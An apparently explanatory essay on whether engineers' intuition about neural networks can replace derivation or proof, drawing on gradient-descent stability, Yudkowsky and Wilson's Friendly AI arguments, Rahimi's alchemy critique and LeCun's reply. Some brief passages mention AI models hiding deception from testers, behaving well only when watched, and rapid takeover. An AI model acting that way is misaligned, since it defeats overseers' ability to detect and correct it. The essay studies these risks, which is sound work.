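# Whether engineers' intuition about a complex AI system can stand in for a proven derivation of its behaviour

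## What it can mean to understand an artificial system

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program written by engineers sets the weights, changing them step by step until the network does well at some task, such as recognising objects in photographs or continuing a piece of text. Today's chatbots are made this way. The engineers know the rules of the training process completely, because they wrote them, but they can rarely work out from those rules what the finished system will do. They therefore rely on experience of which settings tend to work, which signs indicate a problem, and what effect a change ought to have.

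Researchers disagree about whether engineers' experience with a system amounts to understanding it. Some hold that only a derivation counts as understanding, meaning an argument from the rules and stated assumptions to a conclusion about what the system does. Others think experience is enough, because the systems engineers build with it work well. Some doubt that anyone can derive the behaviour of such systems at all, while others expect approximate calculations, checked against measurement, to serve where strict proof is out of reach. Part of the disagreement arises because "understand" covers several kinds of knowledge, which people want for different purposes.

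*Local rules* govern a system's parts, as the training program's update rule governs each weight. *Large-scale behaviour* is what the whole system does, such as the pressure of a gas or the answers of a chatbot. Large-scale behaviour is called *emergent* when it is not evident from the local rules, though it may still be possible to derive it from them.

### A short program and a long list of numbers

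The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits the whole training process into 200 lines of code. The program trains a tiny language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, on a list of 32,000 first names. The model has 4,192 weights, which start out as small random numbers. At each step, the program takes one name and has the model assign a probability to every symbol that might come next. It then computes the *loss*, a number that measures the error. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct symbol, averaged over the name. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct symbol a probability of 1, and about 3.3 if it gives equal probability to all 27 symbols (the alphabet plus a marker for where a name begins and ends).

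Next comes the improvement. For every weight the program works out a gradient: how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. If the gradient is 4, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004, so the program lowers the weight instead. Doing this to all the weights at once, over and over, is *gradient descent*. Write θ for the full list of weights, L for the loss and ∇L for the list of gradients, and the rule is

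θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

The number η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. It is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that engineers choose before training starts, like the number of layers in the network. Karpathy's program uses Adam, a refinement of the rule that adapts the step for each weight separately. After 1,000 steps the loss has fallen to about 2.37, and the program prints plausible names such as "kamon" and "karai", although nobody wrote a rule for making up names.

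Commercial systems differ mainly in scale. Karpathy says modern language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but the method can still be written in a short program. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes another of Karpathy's projects, a complete ChatGPT-style system with training code and a web page to chat on, in around 8,000 lines. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the components as the architecture (the way the network chains simple operations together), the data, the task as expressed by the loss, and the learning rule. All of these can be inspected, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. They argue that complexity is the obstacle to a theory, since nothing is hidden. OpenAI describes its position similarly in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), saying that it designs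 the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) based an argument on this contrast in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students who take a course on the subject come to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect each of them, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they grasped how the network tells a cat from a dog. A complete description is therefore not enough for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the description must also be short enough for a person to think with.

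Lillicrap and Kording doubt that difficult tasks can be reduced to a few rules. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no such list, and any handful of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to resemble Go, because most of what a network must know comes from the world, much of which has no short summary. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, had mostly stalled at about 100,000 numbers, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either.

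This is a good reason to expect any full account of a trained network to be long, but a weaker reason to expect the same of every statement about a network. Physicists cannot follow each atom of a gas, but they can describe the gas well by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reject this comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their history, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Trained weights look more like brain cells than atoms in this respect. But Lillicrap and Kording want a description that could itself do the task, such as picking out the cat. Whether a training run will be stable is a much smaller question, and an answer need not contain anything about cats or balloons.

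They also accept that someone may one day find a readable account of a trained network, and there has been some progress since 2019. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with most of their connections forced to zero and isolated the part that picks the right closing quotation mark in a line of Python code. That part still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and it failed when they deleted its few connections. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and most of what goes on inside them remains unexplained.

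### Four grades of knowledge, on one parabola

There are grades of partial knowledge between knowing a system's rules and knowing its outcome. A network with a single weight x is enough to distinguish them. Let its loss be the parabola f(x) = λx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0. The larger the curvature λ, the more steeply the loss rises on either side.

An engineer who knows nothing about λ might see the loss climb and then explode during training, when it should fall. The engineer lowers the learning rate, starts again, and the loss falls. This is *tuning*, adjusting a system's settings by trial until it performs well. Much everyday work on networks is tuning. Lillicrap and Kording describe practitioners looking at histograms of a network's internal signals and gradients to see whether learning has stalled for some trivial reason, then adjusting the learning rate or another hyperparameter.

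A second engineer can explain why the remedy works. The length of each step is proportional to the slope, so in a steep valley a step can carry x past the bottom and up the opposite wall. If x lands higher than it started, the slope there is steeper, the next step is longer, and the error grows. Large steps are therefore risky in steep valleys. This is *first-principles intuition*, a qualitative expectation drawn from the basic mechanism without a full calculation. It carries over to networks the engineer has never trained, while a remembered setting may not. But it gives no number, so an engineer who has only this intuition cannot tell whether a learning rate of 0.1 is safe at a curvature of 19. One can call tuning experience and first-principles intuition together *working knowledge*.

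To calculate the number, the engineer treats the network's loss as a parabola with the curvature measured at the loss's lowest point. The real loss is not a parabola, but almost any smooth loss looks like one near its lowest point, where the slope vanishes and the curvature dominates. The limit for parabolas is λ = 2/η, so with η = 0.1 training should be stable below a curvature of 20 and unstable above it. Nobody has shown that the real loss stays near the parabola over the whole distance that the steps cover. The result is a *tested calculation*, a derivation that uses unproved approximations and that engineers come to trust when its predictions match measurements.

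A *proof* has no such gap, because every step in it is mathematically valid. For the exact parabola the slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ.

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, and after t steps

xₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ x₀.

The error dies away if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and λ means λ < 2/η. Above that limit the factor is below −1, and x jumps from one wall to the other, further out each time. For η = 0.1 the formula gives these values:

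| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Size of the error after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 (one step reaches the bottom) |
| 19 | −0.9 | about 0.005 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 (x jumps back and forth for ever) |
| 21 | −1.1 | about 117 |

When the curvature rises by about a tenth, from 19 to 21, the final error grows more than twenty-thousandfold. An engineer relying on working knowledge could easily miss this. At a curvature of 19 the weight already jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at every step. But the loss depends on the square of x, so the loss curve falls smoothly by 19 per cent per step and doesn't show how near the limit is.

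The same formula applies separately to each direction of a parabolic valley in many dimensions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes a valley with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, the curvature limit is about 22, and the error shrinks in both directions. At 0.11, the limit is about 18, so the error grows along the steep direction while it shrinks along the shallow one, and the run diverges. A network with a billion weights has a billion directions, and the run diverges if even one of them is too steep.

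These conclusions are certain only for a parabola. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) treats valleys whose walls rise more slowly than a parabola's. Above the limit 2/η the lowest point is still unstable, but the steps can settle into alternating between two points instead of diverging. For example, f(x) = 21 ln cosh x has curvature 21 at the bottom and nearly straight walls further up. With η = 0.1, gradient descent started near the bottom ends up alternating between roughly 0.39 and −0.39. An engineer who treated this loss as a parabola would correctly predict that x cannot come to rest at the bottom, but would wrongly expect the error to grow without bound. The case matters in practice because Cohen and colleagues found real networks that keep learning right at the limit.

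So these grades of understanding can't simply be ranked with proof at the top. The proof is certain but describes a curve that no engineer trains, while the tuner's fallible knowledge is about the actual network. The calculation connects the two, but it relies on an assumption that only measurement can check.

### Improving, predicting, guaranteeing

Which grade of understanding is good enough depends on its purpose. An engineer may want to *improve* a system, *predict* what it will do in an untried setting, or *guarantee* that it will never do some particular thing. Whether working knowledge can stand in for a derivation may differ in each case.

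An engineer can improve training on the parabola by tuning alone, lowering the learning rate, watching the loss and keeping what works. Real networks, too, are still trained with methods found largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in the daily work, as Simon and colleagues concede even though they want a mathematical theory and argue that one is on its way. Knowing the local rules does help with improvement. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the loss can build variants of a network, whereas the finished weights are of little use beyond the exact task the network already does.

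Prediction requires more. Suppose the engineer halves the learning rate to 0.05 and wants to know how steep a valley the training run can now tolerate. The engineer can tell by intuition that the limit is steeper than before, but needs a calculation to get the figure of 40. No comparable calculation exists for the finished system's behaviour. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, uses the example of a chatbot asked for a poem, where nobody can determine from the training code which poem it will write, or whether it will comply, so people find out by running it. Some quantities can therefore be calculated while others in the same system cannot, and a claim that engineers "can predict" a network means little unless it specifies the quantity.

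A guarantee has to hold in cases that nobody has tried. A thousand good runs at curvatures up to 19 do not guarantee anything at 21, whereas the proof covers both, provided that the loss is a parabola. Gyges grants that people drive cars without knowing how the engine works and take medicines whose action nobody has fully explained. This is usually fine. But in Gyges's view, not understanding a model makes it harder to verify that it will do what its makers want.

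In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind defines rigour as the disciplined use of methods and standards that serve a field's aims, and divides it into three forms that cut across these uses. *Conceptual rigour* is clarity about basic terms such as "intelligence" and "understanding". *Epistemic rigour* is establishing knowledge carefully, whether by proof, testable hypotheses or controlled experiment. Nguyen judges it by whether results can be reproduced and whether researchers can anticipate behaviour before an experiment and explain it afterwards. *Operational rigour* is making systems meet stated performance standards through testing and monitoring, above all with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score.

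Other fields need operational rigour too. In aeronautics it confirms that a machine behaves as a well-understood theory requires, and in medicine it secures reliable results although doctors understand the mechanism only in part. Nguyen thinks AI has gone further, because existing theory often neither constrains nor predicts how its systems behave or fail. In AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigour "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it." This works as well as it does because developers can use the same score to judge a system and to improve it, in a tight loop that practical and ethical limits rule out in medicine. Nguyen does not think the arrangement is permanent. Earlier AI programs with explicit, hand-written rules were easy to trace and explain but failed outside narrow settings.

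In Nguyen's account, testing takes the place of theory, and intuition does not. Engineers use intuition to choose which settings to try first, but they decide which to keep by measuring the results. Elsewhere, the paper lists expert intuition with extensive search and manual tuning as what practitioners fall back on because they have no principle for setting hyperparameters. Nguyen counts that as a weakness because, when results depend so heavily on the settings, it is hard to tell whether one method beat another on its merits or because someone tuned it better.

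Nguyen also argues that good benchmark results are not enough to ensure alignment, the design of systems that act according to their designers' values or serve humanity's good. Benchmarks can measure progress in capability, which mostly concerns what a system can do. But alignment also concerns what a highly capable system must not do, including under conditions unlike those of its training. Nguyen therefore argues that people need to understand these systems well enough to anticipate a wrong objective before it causes harm.

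## The view that only a derivation counts as understanding

Two decades before Nguyen called for a better understanding of AI systems, a small group of researchers made a stricter demand. Neural networks were then one unfashionable method among many. The researchers thought nobody should build a powerful AI without an argument showing what goals it would continue to have. They were mainly concerned with how much confidence a designer could justify, and they thought experience and a good feeling about a design justified very little.

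### One property, shown in advance

In 2005, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, were arguing about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could reason about any subject as people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation he had co-founded, wanted such a machine to be "Friendly", meaning that it would have, and keep, goals that are good for humanity. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) objected that any AI that worked would be too complex for anyone to guarantee this.

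Two weeks later Michael Wilson, who was working on AI designs himself, gave two reasons for wanting a guarantee (*Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, 2005). The technical reason was that an AI's goals become highly unpredictable unless designers tightly constrain how those goals can change. The other was that people are "usually wrong" when they are confident that something will work but have no technical argument for it.

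Wilson wanted to prove only that the system's goals would stay within a certain region. He did not require predictions of its thoughts or particular actions, and he agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible. The parabola from the previous section shows how one can prove a bound without making a forecast. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature λ changes unpredictably from step to step, but always stays between 0 and 20. Nobody can then predict where x will be after 50 steps. But the factor 1 − 0.1λ lies between −1 and 1 at every step, so x can never end up further from the bottom than it started.

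Wilson thought that demanding such a proof made several powerful techniques difficult or impossible to use, including genetic algorithms (which breed programs by random variation and selection) and some neural networks. He compared methods that allow a proof to "hard" real-time software, which must meet every deadline, and other methods to "soft" real-time software, which may miss a few. He believed he had found replacements for the lost techniques, but he offered this only as a personal opinion, and nobody had yet shown that a provable design could run on real computers. He thought that if the proof turned out to be impossible, developers should perhaps go ahead with the best methods they had, but he objected to people giving up before they had tried hard.

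Yudkowsky had already made the demand a personal rule. In the message that Loosemore was answering, he granted that people build some technology without knowing what they are doing. But because his concern was "Friendly AI, not AI," he had renounced "blind exploration" and would understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. He scorned the claim that mathematics could not provide such understanding, and thought his critics were treating their own failure to see a method as evidence that there was none.

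### "Don't guess. Know."

Yudkowsky developed the argument in two essays from 2008. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* begins with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky tells him that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it cannot be what makes a network work well. He then lists plans for building AI that he kept hearing, such as running the most advanced neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, copying a brain neuron by neuron, or evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. He says each plan let people believe they could build intelligence without understanding it.

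He compares these people to alchemists, most of whom, he supposes, did not feel hampered by their ignorance of chemistry. They memorised things one could do with acid and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was difficult to make. An alchemist with forty years of experience had no better grounds for expecting to make gold than a beginner did. The comparison seriously challenges working knowledge because it suggests that experienced practitioners may be unable to sense what they are missing.

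In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky criticises people who expect good results from a design because it resembles something they like, such as those who praise neural networks for being decentralised like democracies. He says designers should expect good results only if they have a good idea of specifically how the design will produce them. They need not know the program's exact state in advance, or what the AI will invent, but he says a design that its makers merely hope will work "will fail". He sets a higher standard for friendliness, telling designers to ask whether they are *forced* to believe that the AI will be Friendly.

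Evidence can be compatible with a belief without proving it. A thousand good runs on the parabola did not establish what would happen in steeper valleys, but the algebra did.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, understood Yudkowsky to hold an AI's goals to so strict a standard for two reasons. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could grow within weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, and that its values while weak would be a poor guide to its values once strong. If so, developers would learn little about the strong system by testing the weak one, and they would get no second attempt. Hanson doubted that a single project would pull so far ahead. He expected developers and their insurers to test for possible harms and to slow down where necessary. The case for proof is therefore strongest if AI improves suddenly, because testing is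 much more useful when developers can watch a system's goals and correct them as it improves.

Hanson also warned against relying on insight, since some systems may be "a mass of details" that people must master one by one. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether anyone is likely to find them soon. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about cats and balloons later gave some support to Hanson's view, at least for tasks such as object recognition.

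### Alchemy at a machine-learning conference

The comparison with alchemy reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for earlier work with Benjamin Recht. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as saying, "Machine learning has become alchemy." The comparison allowed for real achievements, since he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and Rahimi did not want systems that govern healthcare or influence elections to rest on that kind of knowledge.

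Part of his evidence was a set of puzzling training failures, which Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, reviewed the following week. One came from an engineer named Boris, who had run into trouble after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague had since found the cause in Adam, the refinement of gradient descent that Karpathy's program also uses. Adam keeps a running average v of the square of each weight's gradient g,

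v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam's v starts at zero and is too small at first, so at step t Adam divides it by 1 − β₂ᵗ. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the first divisor is 0.001. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which made the divisor zero at every step. So this failure was an ordinary software bug, and the colleague could explain it completely from the local rules.

The other failures are harder to dismiss. Two reports from users of TensorFlow, Google's software for training networks, showed that adding the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a very different valley. The order matters because a computer rounds after every addition. Working to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. An engineer can know every setting of such a run and still not know which valley it will reach. In another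 example, gradient descent never settled into a minimum of a small two-layer network. A colleague objected that the problem was extremely lopsided. Its condition number was 10²⁰; for a parabolic valley, this is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. Rahimi and Recht lowered it to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

Rahimi also complained about explanations that only sound like explanations. Batch normalisation, a popular technique, rescales the signals inside a network to keep their average and spread steady over each batch of examples. Its inventors said it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in those signals as the weights change. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) accepts that researchers may use speculation to pass on intuitions, but finds the key terms here too vague for the claim to be true or false. Rahimi and Recht admired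 batch normalisation and agreed that it works "amazingly well in practice", but they didn't understand it either. François Chollet, another Google researcher, thought the problem was widespread. In a magazine article that Willison (2018) quoted, he described practitioners as relying on "folklore and magic spells."

Tuning can hide a lack of understanding. Rahimi and Recht describe how practitioners adjust a network's architecture until the usual training methods can fit it. A method that reduces the training error faster may then do worse on new data, because people chose the architecture to suit the old method. An engineer may have learned from experience that a faster optimiser is better, without realising that this depends on the network's design.

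Rahimi and Recht considered better experiments the most important part of rigour, particularly controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain complex systems, and did not ask for a proof of everything. They wanted researchers to ask whether an explanation gets to the bottom of a problem or only provides an intuition. When Yann LeCun of Facebook objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering has almost always come before theory, Rahimi agreed in *Response to Yann LeCun* that alchemical methods were important and wrote, "Math for math's sake won't help." He admired people who quickly build up intuitions and make systems that work, and he wanted them to teach the rest of the field through simple experiments and simple theorems. Like Yudkowsky, he distrusted success without explanation, but he would have accepted a good experiment where Wilson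 wanted a proof.

Cryptography offers a closer parallel to what Wilson wanted. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a response to Rahimi's talk by a teacher of the subject, compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work on public keys. A cipher is secure only if it withstands attacks that its designer never thought of, and for centuries people trusted ciphers that others later broke. Wilson gives no figures for his claim that confidence without a technical argument is usually wrong. The claim is most believable in fields like cryptography, where an opponent looks for the case that nobody tried.

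### What the builders concede

Some of the people who know neural networks best agree that they don't understand them. In a 2023 CBS News interview, Scott Pelley suggested to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that people had designed these systems. Hinton disagreed. "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm," he said, comparing this to designing the principle of evolution. He said that the algorithm produces complicated networks when it is applied to data, and that people don't really understand how those networks do what they do. But he also said that people have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing" until things get really complicated.

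Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and calling this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He compared training a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the architecture, data and training method, much as a grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis. The grower's choices roughly determine where the plant grows, but its exact shape is impossible to predict. Amodei's conclusion about safety is close to Wilson's. Because developers cannot see a model's internal mechanisms, he argued, they cannot meaningfully predict whether it will act in harmful ways they never intended, and they struggle to rule this out.

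Amodei also explains why testing may miss the most worrying behaviour. Developers look for deception by talking to their models, but a deceptive model might hide it. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable. Developers also learn of a new way to trick a model into revealing dangerous knowledge only when somebody finds it. In some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law requires explanations that developers cannot give.

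But Amodei wants to inspect the finished network with something like a medical scanner, rather than derive its behaviour from its training rules. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features" (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He hoped such a scan would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, but this would still fall short of proof. His admission is significant because customers would prefer to hear the opposite, though he also hoped Anthropic would gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

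Yudkowsky's own position has changed less. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that AI still looks more like alchemy than chemistry. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a chemistry of AI is still possible. People once wrongly thought that chemistry could never explain life. People understand all the principles behind the chess computer Deep Blue, which programmers wrote by hand. But the supplement grants that a large language model may have no description that is both complete and short, since the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread across a thousand places. It also grants that knowing the architecture reveals almost nothing about what the individual weights do.

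### A missing understanding or a missing guarantee

These admissions do not show that understanding requires a full derivation, and the supplement itself has good examples to the contrary. People understand fire well enough to start it, control it and explain why it happens, although nobody can say which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. Similarly, a mechanic who understands a car's differential cannot predict everything it will do. The differential is the set of gears that lets the left and right wheels turn at different speeds, and the gears ensure that

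(left speed + right speed) / 2 = speed of the casing that drives them.

If the casing turns 100 times a minute and one wheel is stuck, the other turns 200 times. This rule fails when the teeth wear down and slip, but then a mechanic can see that it no longer applies.

The supplement also notes that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain. She has derived nothing, but it would be odd to say she doesn't understand you. In 2005 Yudkowsky himself asked Loosemore for an example of a technical understanding that helped people make "better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes". An engineer's first-principles intuition can sometimes help people make such guesses too. The claim that understanding requires a derivation is therefore too strong, even by the standards of those who come closest to making it.

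A mechanic who predicts how gears will move has an advantage over a mother who predicts her child's behaviour from experience, because the rule for gears comes with the conditions under which it holds. The mother may be right for thirty years and then be astonished without warning. An engineer who relies on intuition about a complex AI system is in much the same position, because intuition gives no figure for where it stops being reliable.

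The claim that there can be no guarantee without a derivation is much easier to defend. The exception is a system with so few possible inputs that someone can check them all. Checking every input soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Karpathy's toy program for inventing names uses 27 symbols, which can form about 206 trillion sequences of ten, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than six years. A guarantee about unchecked inputs needs an argument that covers them.

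A guarantee also demands far more reliability than tuning does. Suppose an engineer's expectations are right nine times out of ten. This is excellent for tuning, where a wrong guess means one failed run. But if a system is safe only when twenty expectations all hold, each with the same independent chance of being right, the probability that it is safe is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. So Wilson's position does not depend on his claim that engineers are usually wrong, because engineers who are usually right can still be unable to guarantee that a system is safe.

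### Networks that worked anyway

The obvious objection to Yudkowsky's standard is that neural networks succeeded without anyone meeting it. A reader made this point early, in a comment on a 2012 reposting of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*: "You can build things you don't understand." The reader added that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat other methods. Yudkowsky had listed running advanced neural network algorithms on enormous computers among the plans that excused people from understanding intelligence, and roughly that plan worked. The 2025 supplement acknowledges that attempts to understand intelligence met with years of dead ends and that progress came from "growing" AIs.

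Defenders can reply that the standard was always about safety, and the texts of 2005 largely support them. Yudkowsky said then that his concern was Friendly AI. Wilson wrote that it seemed "entirely possible" to build an AI without such understanding, given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but Wilson thought this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. Even in 2008 Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain or simulating evolution would eventually produce intelligence, but he objected that the builders would have no reason to expect a good outcome.

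But the reply covers only part of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. "If I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't" is a claim about whether a design will function, since he sets the higher standard for friendliness separately. He also argued that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of aerodynamic lift. The Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon in 1783 believing that smoke held it up. They had the wrong theory, but they could build, test and try again. Yudkowsky underestimated how much engineers could get to work through trial and measurement.

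This mistake is a reason to be cautious about his other predictions, but it doesn't refute the argument about safety. Trial and error made networks capable because engineers could see the errors and the errors did little damage. Engineers can quickly find out whether a network recognises cats, for example, by testing it on photographs. They may not find out whether a system has acquired a goal they never intended, particularly if it behaves well whenever they are watching.

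Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a practical objection to this standard in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He warned that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important, and would also finish too late, after somebody else had built the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was the same problem as AGI with the unstable solutions crossed out, not a separate part that one could add to a design. Vladimir Nesov added that there was no point in finishing sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Legg still held that a small group working on a harder problem with fewer methods was unlikely to be first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future.

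Legg's objection concerns what people should do when nobody can meet the standard, not whether the standard is correct. The standard's defenders have answered this differently. Wilson was prepared to let development continue with the best methods available if proof turned out to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares now want developers to stop trying to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, until a mature science of intelligence exists.

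## The view that working knowledge is enough

Waiting for a theory also has drawbacks. Yann LeCun, who pioneered the kind of network that made image recognition practical, made this the main point of his reply to Rahimi's talk. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He was not against understanding, and had organised workshops to bring mathematicians and network builders together. But he thought that inventing new methods was a separate goal, and that researchers should not drop a method that works just because nobody can yet explain it.

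According to LeCun, people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists prefer to study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. If he is right, refusing to build a system until it can be explained may mean that it is never explained.

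### Ten years of methods with guarantees

LeCun's most pointed example came from his own field. The loss of a neural network usually has many valleys, and gradient descent can settle in a poor one. Take a network with a single weight x and the loss

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 0.5.

This curve has one valley near x = −1.04, where the loss is about 0.19, and another near x = 0.96, where it is about 0.79. If training starts at x = 2 and takes small steps, it settles in the nearer valley, at about four times the lowest possible loss. A *convex* loss, such as the parabola, has no second valley, so someone who uses a convex method can prove in advance that training will come as close as they like to the lowest loss.

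LeCun wrote that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training them was not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error, and worked on "provable" convex methods instead. The networks had already performed well in many situations, and they still had no such guarantee when he was writing in 2017. LeCun is not neutral, and he gave no figures for how well the neglected networks did, but their later success makes his main point hard to dispute. A convex method was guaranteed to reach the lowest training error it was capable of, but it could still be bad at a task such as recognising cats.

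The story is a good argument against choosing methods for their guarantees when the aim is performance, but a weaker one against Wilson, who wanted a guarantee for the sake of safety.

LeCun returned to the success of neural networks in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said that within eighteen months of the first papers on speech recognition with deep networks, practically every phone that recognised speech was using one. He also credited networks with automatic emergency braking in cars, which he said had cut frontal collisions by 40 per cent. The study he cites for this figure dates from 2015 and concerns low-speed braking in rear-end crashes, so it probably came too early to measure much of the effect of the networks that spread after 2013. Crash figures are still the right kind of evidence for his view, because people can count crashes without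 deriving what a braking system will do.

### Steam and wings

The steam engine and the aeroplane are the stronger examples on LeCun's list of inventions, because both came before the theory that explained them. The computer is a weaker one. LeCun says it came before computer science, but Alan Turing published a mathematical theory of computing machines in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The list also leaves out inventions that never worked. Ingenious people tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines without a theory to show that it was impossible.

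James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. For those 55 years, engineers built better engines without the theory. In older engines, a spray of cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. Watt saw that this wasted heat, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel and let the cylinder stay hot. This is a good example of first-principles intuition. But mine owners did not have to trust Watt's reasoning, because they could compare how much coal two engines burned to pump the same amount of water.

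Carnot added something that no comparison of coal bills could have shown, which was a limit on every heat engine, including engines that nobody had built. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the condenser / temperature of the steam),

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Hotter steam at 180 °C raises it to about 35 per cent. An engineer who had only working knowledge could go on improving the valves for years without learning that the real gains lay in hotter steam.

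Boilers also burst, and some of the explosions killed people. These failures show how uneven working knowledge can be within one machine. An owner could regularly judge from the coal bill how well the engine ran, but a weakening plate could go unnoticed until it gave way. The missing theory of heat was not to blame for the deaths, since Carnot's limit concerns how much work an engine can do and doesn't determine how much pressure an iron plate can bear.

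Orville and Wilbur Wright had a different problem, because the knowledge they inherited was wrong. Builders of the time estimated the lift of a wing with a formula of the form

lift = k × area × speed²,

where k depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The Wrights found in 1901 that their glider lifted much less than the published figures implied. An error in k is expensive. If the published value is half as large again as the true one, the wing needs 50 per cent more area to carry the same weight, or has to fly about 22 per cent faster. The brothers built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of model wings in it and designed their next machines from their own figures. They flew under power in December 1903. No mathematical theory available to them in 1901 could have supplied the numbers.

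Theory came late for both the steam engine and the aeroplane, as LeCun says, but intuition did not take its place in the meantime. Watt used intuition to decide what to change, and the Wrights decided what to measure after their glider disappointed them. Measurements then showed who was right, and in flight they contradicted the figures that experienced people had been using.

The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert rejects the historical comparison. He told VentureBeat that engineers of the kind LeCun admires built on natural science and so understood the underlying mechanisms well. He gave the example of dams, which engineers know how to build across a stream or a large river because theory captures the basic dynamics at any size. He thinks large language models have grown beyond what researchers know how to investigate scientifically.

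This is doubtful as history, at least for Watt, but Gilbert's point about size is good. The Wrights could learn about a full-sized wing from a model that fitted in a wooden box because they had a roughly correct rule for how lift grows with area and speed. An engineer who tests a small network and then builds one a thousand times larger needs a similar rule. Nguyen observes that methods which scale well often keep improving with more data and computing power, and that this success has reduced the need for explanations. But researchers are still revising the formulas that describe this improvement, and a steady fall in average error doesn't show which new abilities or faults a larger model will have.

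### Ciphers before they had a theory

Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares its early days to alchemy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He was answering LeCun's joke that people who stick to methods they can analyse are like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

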